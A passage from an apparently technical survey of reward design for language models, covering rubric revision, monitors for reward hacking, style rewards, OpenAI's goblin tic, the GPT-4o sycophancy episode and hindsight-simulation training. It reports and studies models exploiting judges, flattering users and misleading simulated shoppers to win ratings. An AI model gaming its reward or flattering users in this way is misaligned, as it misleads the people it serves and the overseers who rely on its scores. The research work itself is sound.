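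With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard, against 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, while removing the checks on content lowered it by 1.2. Revision therefore seems to matter, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 without revision. Across the other benchmarks and models, the full method usually beat the best alternative, mostly by less than two points.

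The researchers also trained a new model on the final, revised rubric from the start. It scored only 9.0, compared with 8.8 for the untrained model and 10.6 for the model trained on the original rubric. They infer that the sequence of revisions matters, because a rubric adapted to the mistakes a model makes late in training may not suit a model early in training. The difference could also be due to chance, since each result comes from one run. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training begins, a method that could be combined with revision or dropout.

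### Noticing that training has gone wrong

The training reward can keep rising after quality starts to fall, so it doesn't help in deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues instead look for a widening gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so they use it only for periodic checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and collect the answers it then writes, which score well from the beginning. They then measure how likely the same policy is to write those answers when it can't see the rubric:

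$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer. The difference is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the difference levelled off or reversed partway through training, while the training reward kept rising.

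Researchers usually don't know exactly when a policy began to exploit its judge, which makes detectors hard to test. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solve this by planting a known weakness. They add 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as certain words, blessings or praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

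An AI agent then searched the training logs without knowing about the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the trick was and narrowed down when it began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimate of the start was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six cases involved one small policy, and real weaknesses in a judge are probably harder to spot than a planted habit of self-praise.

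Most of these methods are meant to detect a policy exploiting its judge, and they can miss a fault in the rubric itself. A stronger judge with the same rubric still ignores defects the rubric doesn't list, and the log-probability test treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel's rubric score, the log-probability measure and the HealthBench score all improved. The decline appeared only when the panel compared whole answers without a rubric.

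## Style as the target: voice, personality and good writing

Sometimes a developer wants a particular style for its own sake. A company might want its dinner planner to sound like a cheerful aunt, or its story generator to write like a good novelist. The reward then has to detect the style without encouraging the policy to overdo it.

### Rewards from style classifiers

The simplest source of a reward for style is a classifier, a model that labels text as, for example, formal or informal. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) used classifiers to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to combine styles such as negative and informal. The model completed short prompts like "One of the most", and a separate classifier for each style scored the result.

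A classifier first computes a raw score, which can be any number, and then converts it into a probability that the text has the style. The researchers compared several ways of turning these outputs into a reward. These are the results for negative and informal text:

| Reward | Texts with both styles | Perplexity (lower is usually more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34% | – |
| Sum of probabilities | 39% | 77 |
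| Sum of raw scores | 53% | 99 |
| +1 or −1 for each style | 57% | 32 |
| More weight on whichever style is further off | 60% | 31 |

The same classifiers supplied both the reward and the test scores, which inflates the results for all the trained models. But people also preferred texts from the last method to those from the raw-score method, for style and for sounding natural.

A classifier's output measures how certain it is that a text is informal, not how informal a reader would like the text to be. Suppose a text has even odds of counting as informal, and each slang word triples the odds. One slang word brings the probability to 75%, two to 90% and three to 96%. The raw score, the logarithm of the odds, keeps rising by 1.1 with each slang word, so the policy can always gain by adding more. In the experiments, models trained on raw scores often became highly repetitive when the penalty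 for drift was badly set.

A pass-or-fail reward removes the incentive to add more slang after the first slang word. Rewarding the probability keeps that incentive strong, even though later words raise the probability very little, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group. If all 16 outputs score between 97% and 99%, the ones with the most slang are still strongly reinforced.

Styles that are easy to detect are easy to exaggerate, because a policy can easily add their obvious markers. De Langis and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which a model trained to be positive answers every prompt with "This is great, I love it!" *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that length gets too much weight because it fits into a single-number reward more easily than a subtle quality like conciseness.

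### Reward models for stories

Good writing has no such obvious markers, so researchers train reward models on choices between stories. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters compare over 4,000 pairs of stories. A conventional reward model, which only gives each story a score, agreed with screenwriters on 54.1% of 500 new pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

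A reward model that writes an analysis of both stories before choosing did better. To train it, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain its choices and kept about 1,400 explanations, for pairs where Gemini picked the screenwriters' favourite regardless of which story came first. They trained the reward model to imitate these explanations, then trained it on further pairs with a reward of +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. It agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.

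Nobody should expect 100%, because readers disagree with each other. When three professional readers judged pairs of stories for Motwani and colleagues, all three made the same choice 70.8% of the time, so two of them agreed about 81% of the time on average. Each pair compared a story from a trained model with one from its untrained version, so these pairs may have been easier to judge than the screenwriters' pairs.

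A reward model that is wrong about a third of the time can still improve a model's writing. Li, Lei and colleagues used theirs to train a model with 72 billion parameters. On 300 prompts, people preferred the trained model's stories 72.4% of the time and the starting model's 17.5%. The researchers also trained a version that differed only in using the conventional reward model. People preferred stories from the full method to that version's 62.7% of the time.

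Screenwriters are expensive, so Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built about 100,000 pairs mostly without them. Nearly half the pairs started from stories that people had written, and the researchers used three methods to decide which story in a pair was better:

- They took two human stories from the same genre or author and counted the one with more readers as better.
- They had a language model spoil a human story in a limited way, for instance by changing only the ending.
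- They had two language models continue the opening of a human story but showed only one of them how the author had continued it. That model's version counted as better.

The researchers did not use the author's own continuation as the better story in the third method because, in early tests, a reward model trained on human text against machine text learned quickly and then performed poorly. Surface differences made the two too easy to tell apart. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the second and third methods on only 20 examples each.

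Their test has 1,133 items, each with one best story and three others, so random guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and several general reward models did worse than guessing. The new reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 75.0%. Language models proposed most of the rankings, which people then checked, so a high score partly reflects agreement with other models. Existing reward models did much worse when the best story was by a human, which suggests they favour machine prose.

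### When judges undervalue expert prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory found a similar preference in scientific writing. They removed one section from each of a set of well-written papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of about the same length. Both models then judged the originals against the replacements. When asked only which version was better, they chose the machine-written one between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the writer and the judge. When they scored the sections with model-generated rubrics, the machine-written version won every time.

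The generated rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results from the paper, so a section could score well by summarising the whole paper, while the human author lost points for deliberately leaving most of it out. Rubrics for medical answers similarly rewarded extra material.

The study assumes that the published section is better. That is plausible for carefully selected papers, but a judge that prefers the machine version may sometimes be right.

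### Rubrics that learn from experts

Li, Jin and colleagues then used the human originals to improve the rubrics. They started with an instruction that tells a language model how to write a rubric for a given section. Another model reviewed cases where the resulting rubrics scored machine text above the original, then rewrote the instruction so that rubrics would score the originals higher relative to the machine text. The revised instruction had to favour the originals for their quality, without relying on "superficial tells". A length limit on the instruction kept the model from simply adding requirements.

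They repeated this seven times, using eight papers to revise the instruction and five others to test it. On the test papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the human-written sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the machine-written ones. The later rubrics rewarded concision, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

To check whether such a rubric only detects human authorship, the researchers compared GPT-5.6 with human papers of different quality. The human papers led by 1.39 points in the best-written group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the worst. A rubric that only detected human authorship would presumably have given all three groups a similar lead.

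The researchers next used the learned rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. GPT-5.6, which had not been the judge in training, scored the results on a scale where the human original gets 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
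| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores favour the trained model because they come from the kind of rubric it trained on. In two small blind tests, the researchers preferred the trained model to the starting model by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. Neither test compared the model with human writers. The researchers attribute the weak Wikipedia result partly to the judge they used in training.

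For papers, a single set of rubrics wasn't enough. After one round of training, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human originals. The researchers then learned a second set of rubrics to expose its remaining faults. The model scored 7.0 on this set, compared with 10.4 before any training. Another round of training, on both sets, raised its score on the second set back to 10.4. The second set was closely tailored to this model's faults, since seven of the nine other models in the comparison outscored the human originals on it.

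Motwani and colleagues saw a similar effect in fiction. They trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The score on that criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked around step 100. Their main method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest one half the weight. On one fiction benchmark, the resulting model beat the starting model 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a model trained on all the criteria from the beginning. Training on a fixed rubric with absolute scores also made stories repeat more phrases.

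### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward for a playful personality taught several generations of its models to talk about goblins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

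Staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4's answers, and a second investigation found the first clue to the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per answer in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

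The instruction explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both cases during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It also found that the habit could pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

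OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

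During testing in Codex, OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning creatures. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This suppresses the habit in Codex but doesn't remove it from the model.

OpenAI's evidence fits its explanation well, but the company doesn't describe training the same model without the Nerdy reward. It is therefore hard to know how many of the goblins outside the Nerdy personality came from that reward.

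### Harmless once, annoying a thousand times

OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be charming. Similarly, calling cabbage "humble" in one recipe is harmless, but someone whose dinner planner does it every night will get tired of it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the situation needs. Identifying a tic takes repeated observations, but a count alone isn't enough because a technical term may also have to recur.

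Rewards usually score each answer separately. The training objective averages these scores, so it contains no term for how often the same phrase turns up in answers to other requests. If mentioning a goblin makes each answer slightly better, the objective favours mentioning one in every answer.

A slight preference in the reward can have a large effect. Suppose a starting model mentions a goblin in one answer in a thousand, and the reward gives such answers an extra 0.05. With the drift penalty β at 0.01, the best policy multiplies the odds of a goblin by $e^{0.05/0.01}$, or about 148, so goblins appear in about 13% of answers.

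To measure repetition, a researcher has to look at several outputs together. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks and sampled each model up to ten times per task. For one of their measures, they find the most common five-word opening among a model's $N$ answers to a task. If $p$ is the share of answers with that opening, the repetition score is essentially

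$$T = 100 \times \frac{p - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}$$

The score is 33 if four answers out of ten start with the same five words, and zero if all ten openings differ. The measure misses near-copies, because "Thanks for sending this over" and "Thank you for sending this" count as different openings.

GRPO already produces several answers to each request, so a developer could turn a measure like this into a penalty. The penalty would discourage the dinner planner from starting all 16 recipes for one cupboard the same way, but it wouldn't stop the planner from using the same joke once for each of a thousand cupboards. Preventing that would require counting repeats across requests.

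Measuring vocabulary range can't replace such a count, because all 18 models that Roongta and colleagues studied used a wider range of words than the human writing did, in all four types of text.

### Why a rewarded style spreads

A language model uses mostly the same parameters whether or not a user has chosen the Nerdy personality, so an update that makes mentions of goblins more likely in Nerdy answers can also make them more likely in other answers. The Nerdy reward doesn't discourage this because it scores only Nerdy answers. If the model's outputs are then reused as training data, another model can learn to mention goblins without ever being trained on the reward.

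The spread can also affect what a model says. In the experiments with style classifiers, training for a style changed some of the model's factual claims, for example when it completed prompts about companies. It also shifted emotions that nobody had targeted. For instance, the model trained to be negative and formal expressed more anger than the one trained to be negative and informal.

Warmth seems to have more serious side effects. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. These models learned from examples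 of warm replies, so the effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

A developer can check whether a personality's habits are spreading to responses without it by running the same requests with and without the personality throughout training, as OpenAI did for mentions of goblins. This method only detects habits that someone has thought to count.

### Would a better judge model have caught it?

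Part of the problem with the Nerdy reward was inaccuracy, and a better judge model might have noticed that many of the creatures added nothing to the answer. Better judges also helped in Li, Jin and colleagues' study. Even with the learned rubrics, the weakest judge they tried ranked machine-written stories above human ones, while stronger judges ranked the human stories higher.

If mentioning a goblin makes a playful answer slightly better, a judge that scores every answer perfectly will give each mention a small bonus, and the policy will learn to mention goblins far too often. Scoring individual answers more accurately can't fix this. The judge would need access to other answers, or at least to data on how common goblins have become.

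Even a perfect judge of nerdiness wouldn't stop the style from spreading. It would reward good jokes for users who wanted them, and the model might then joke with users who didn't. A second judge could score the other answers and mark down unwanted playfulness. That should catch a joke told to someone whose dinner party has gone badly, but a mild reference to a goblin in an ordinary answer does so little harm that the judge would probably deduct little or nothing.

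Even strong judges can miss changes that are easy to count. When Li, Jin and colleagues trained their story writer, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Its semicolons rose from 0.15 to 1.44 per hundred words, while the humans used 0.91. The researchers then added a reward, computed by a program, for matching the human statistics. The average sentence fell to 20 words and semicolons to 0.93 per hundred, but the judge's score stayed at 8.2. A better judge could have detected these faults, because long sentences are visible in a single story.

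A more promising approach to tics like the goblins is to have a model search thousands of outputs for habits that nobody has noticed yet. People at OpenAI noticed the goblins before Codex helped trace them to a reward, but the agent that Wang, Hao and colleagues used on training logs found planted bonuses without being told what to look for. Running such a search before reusing outputs as training examples could also keep a tic out of the next model. Someone still has to decide which repeated words are faults, because some are legitimate, as OpenAI found with most uses of "frog" when it checked its list of creatures.

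## Nutrition-like qualities: benefits that come after the rating

When a model plans a user's dinners, the user rates the recipes before a year of eating them can affect their health. Those effects can't be found by reading the model's output, although anyone who reads enough of it can spot stylistic habits such as long sentences and needless mentions of goblins.

### Value now and value later

Let $N$ be the value a user has had from an answer by the time they rate it, and $L$ the value of everything the answer causes afterwards, good or bad. A sincere rating records $N$, but the developer wants to increase

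$$U = N + L$$

In these terms, a nutrition-like quality is one that affects $L$ in a way the user can't yet judge. Suppose the dinner planner can suggest either of two regular dinners:

| Dinner | Value felt now | Later effects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice soaked in bottled sauce | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Egg-fried rice with cabbage | 6 | +1 | 7 |

The user rates the soaked rice higher, although the fried rice is better for them. If the rating is the reward and the drift penalty β is 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of soaked rice over fried rice by $e^2$, or about 7.

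Often the two kinds of value rise together. A clear recipe is pleasanter to read and less likely to go wrong, so rewarding $N$ improves $L$ as well. If both follow bell curves across the starting model's answers to a request, training on $N$ alone changes the average of $U$ by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(N)+\mathrm{Cov}(N,L)}{\beta}$$

Suppose $N$ has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.6 with $L$. If $L$ also has a standard deviation of 1, the top line is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and users still gain overall. If $L$ has a standard deviation of 2, the top line is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and users lose overall. Ratings therefore do the most damage where appealing answers tend to have bad effects and those effects are large.

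Later effects differ from taste because a user can be wrong about them, for instance by thinking a salty stew is healthy. They differ from correctness because no check on the evening of the meal can establish what the stew will do to the eater's arteries. They also come in degrees. Each extra gram of salt does a little more harm, whereas a recipe is either safe or unsafe for someone with a peanut allergy, so somebody has to weigh the harm from salt against other things.

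Economists call something a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. A car repair may have been unnecessary, but the owner never sees how the car would have run without it. Some nutrition-like qualities are easier to judge. A pupil who let a homework helper do all the work will find out at the exam how little they learned, so a developer could ask them afterward. But someone with high blood pressure at sixty can't say whether the dinner planner caused it. Finding out would require comparing groups of people who ate different dinners, and even that would show only an average effect.

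### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

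Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

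It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without the new reward. It also doesn't report how the flattery affected users. But the episode shows that users can initially favour an update that the developer withdraws within days.

### Advice that flatters

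*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how people rate flattering advice and what they intend to do after receiving it. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot took the person's side and the other criticised them. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

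In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in conflicts where online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. Reading a flattering reply made them 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest. Telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect.

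The experiments compare flattery with condemnation. According to a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the live chats used one chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and another instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval, so the experiments can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of criticism.

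Nobody established who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are therefore better evidence that flattery can mislead. All the participants answered straight after reading or chatting, so their answers show what they intended to do but not whether their relationships suffered.

A developer who trained on these ratings would still reward the flattering version. Existing models already tended to flatter users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on posts by people whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

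### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed users for longer. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that expressed feelings and sought friendship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

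| Outcome | Friendly versions minus cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Helpfulness, whole month (0–100) | +0.2, within the margin of error |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, within the margin of error |

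People tired of the friendly versions and came to like the cold ones more, so a reward based on first-session ratings would make the friendly versions' lasting appeal look more than twice as large as it was. A moderately friendly version did best on most measures of appeal and attachment, so maximum friendliness wouldn't have scored highest even on immediate ratings.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants grew more attached to their chatbot while enjoying it less. They estimate that one more person would follow this pattern for every 23 given a friendly version instead of a cold one. They detected no harm to health from friendliness, and the margin of error for emotional health was only 0.05 standard deviations either way. A large average effect within four weeks is therefore unlikely, though a small vulnerable group could still be badly affected.

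The topic of conversation made a slight difference. Participants assigned to personal and emotional topics found the chatbot more engaging in the first session than those assigned to politics, but ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower. Compared with people who had used a chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the political group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful. This is only a possibility, because they didn't randomly assign people between the month-long and single-use studies.

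*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, but without random assignment. It surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. People who are already losing touch with friends may turn to a chatbot, so it is hard to know which came first. The study corrected statistically for the 63% who dropped out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

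### Inferring wants from use

Developers can also measure how much people use a product instead of collecting ratings. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can mislead even a company that only wants its users to be happy.

Their model gives each person an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets an average value $v$ from each item, such as a video, until it has had enough. After each item, it wants another with probability $q$. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Meanwhile, the impulsive side reaches for another item with probability $p$, regardless of what the reflective side wants. On average,

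$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value to the user} = \frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The second term in each formula comes from the items a person consumes after the reflective side has had enough. With $v=2$ and $W=1$, two different changes to the content look the same to the company:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
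| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Stays worthwhile for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the session length, but one doubles the benefit and the other reduces it to zero. If $p$ goes any higher, a user who foresees the result stops visiting, so the company would see use climb steadily and then collapse. When only $p$ can change, the content that maximises use always leaves the user with no net benefit.

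Kleinberg and colleagues compare the company to a party host who refills any empty bowl. That works well for salad, but a guest who has just finished the crisps may want the host to take the bowl away. The host can't tell what the guest wants from the empty bowl, and has to know something about the food or ask. A dinner planner has a further problem, because a long conversation may only mean that the first recipe was bad.

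### Rating with hindsight

If users rate too early, a developer could ask them later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose simulating the later outcome instead of waiting for it. They point out that people who rate advice are partly predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice can influence this prediction. The rating is then closer to $N + \hat{L}$, where $\hat{L}$ is the later value the user expects. A chatbot can raise $\hat{L}$ by exaggerating, without improving $L$.

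Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator an outcome before asking for a verdict. In the main experiment, the chatbot advises shoppers:

1. A language model plays a shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. It asks the chatbot about three products, whose full details only the chatbot can see.
2. The chatbot answers, and the shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
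3. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. With this outcome in view, the simulated shopper compares the service with that of another conversation and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the kind of answer that won more likely.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the third step. The simulator can run without access to the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by praising a product.

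With immediate feedback, a small model (Llama-2-7B) learned to please simulated shoppers while misleading them. Their average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the actual value of their decisions was −0.71. A decision scores −1 if the product fails the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper buys nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. With hindsight feedback, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but the actual value was higher, at 0.18.

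Liang and colleagues then had 200 people do the shopping task with chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

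People were almost equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. Ratings collected only at the end of the conversation would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The simulated future can be wrong. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, the actual value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, so the method can tolerate some error. But shopping is unusually easy to simulate, because a list of product features settles whether the television has 8K resolution. No such list exists for a quarrel or a diet. A chatbot can't persuade a simulator that never sees its words, but training can still find advice whose results the simulator overestimates, much as Dantzig's computer found the vinegar. If the simulator shares a popular mistake about nutrition, the dinner planner will learn to plan meals that reflect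 it.

The simulation also has to end at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight verdicts approach those of an evaluator who sees the whole future as the simulated period gets longer. For slow effects, that period may have to be very long. If each day counts 99.9% as much as the day before, the first 30 days carry only 3% of the total weight, so simulating a month of dinners would miss most of the important effects of salt.

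For credence goods, a simulator could let an evaluator compare outcomes that waiting would never show side by side, such as the same friendship with and without an apology, or the same person after two different diets. The value of that comparison would depend entirely on how accurately the simulator predicted people.

### Proposals for longer horizons

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for a narrow focus on what users prefer at the moment, with too little attention to later consequences. The paper reviews possible long-term effects on thinking, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control. In one year-long study it cites, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost some of their expertise, a loss that a thumbs-up rating would not have captured.

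Denton and colleagues want training signals that cover whole conversations and months or years of use. They warn against copying recommendation systems, whose developers also tried to optimise for long-term value but mostly measured whether users kept coming back. Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the warning, because the friendly chatbots made people want more companionship from AI without making them healthier.

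In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies should offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being. They describe three signals for training it, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's view. The second comes from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users report days or weeks later, such as whether they regret a decision.

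Neither paper reports training a model with such signals, and each of the three signals leaves something unmeasured. Researchers haven't yet shown that the easily obtained scores predict outcomes that matter, so a model could learn to say "how might your sister see it?" in every reply without helping anyone. A predictor can learn only from outcomes that someone has chosen and recorded. Follow-up surveys miss people who don't reply, harm that appears after the survey, and everyone else involved, such as the sister who never got an apology.

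Detecting small effects takes many participants, even when researchers know what to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, a simple trial needs about 6,300 people in each group. Such a trial compares only two versions of a model, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each of thousands of answers. Denton and colleagues note that it is also hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of the model. For now, long-term studies seem better suited to deciding which model to release, or to checking a signal that is easier to collect, than to supplying the reward directly.

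### Who decides what is good for the user?

Even if a developer could measure later effects perfectly, someone would still have to decide how much they count. Suppose the total is $N + wL$, where $w$ is the weight on later effects. In the example of the two dinners, the fried rice is better if $w$ is above 0.4, and the soaked rice is better if $w$ is below 0.4. An eater can be wrong about what the sauce will do to them, but it is much harder to say why caring less about those effects would be a mistake. The paternalism objection is that a company training for its users' long-term good would replace their $w$ with its own.

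Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode themselves, see a short reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and be able to overrule it. They accept that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels still influence people. Denton and colleagues add that standards of well-being vary between cultures. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a person's reflective side as the real ones, which at least leaves the authority with the user, although people can still want ice cream on reflection.

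Someone who knows what is in ice cream and has thought about their doctor's advice may still want it for dessert. One way for a company to avoid imposing its own values is to reward whatever the user endorses later. The eater will probably be glad of the ice cream tomorrow, but might have been equally glad of a pear, so later endorsement may not favour either. The answer also depends on when the developer asks. At sixty the eater may regret years of desserts, but by then the pleasure is over and only the harm to their health remains. An assistant that is good at persuasion could also get people to endorse almost anything it had recommended.

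Another reply is to reward what the user would choose if fully informed. This works for the ice cream, because the eater is already informed and has chosen it. For most requests, though, the developer has to guess what the user would want if informed. A developer who disapproves of ice cream can always decide that anybody who wants it hasn't understood the risks, so this approach can still be paternalistic.

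Goals that users set for themselves require less guessing. If the eater told the planner in January to cut down on sugar, the planner can mention it and then, if the eater still wants ice cream, help choose a flavour. A goal set in January doesn't obviously override a considered decision tonight. The case is harder if the eater also said, "Don't let me talk you out of it." Tonight's request might then be the impulse they were worried about, and they could word it the same way as a considered choice. The planner could ask in January how to handle such a request, for example by waiting ten minutes before giving in.

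User-set goals seem the best of the three replies for choices that people think about. They don't help the planner decide how much salt to put in a recipe when the user has never mentioned salt. The planner still has to choose an amount, and a dietician's guideline is a reasonable default as long as the user can change it. For the dessert, the reward could score whether the planner described the ice cream accurately and respected the user's decision, without adding or subtracting points for the ice cream itself.

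## Personal taste: a reward for one person

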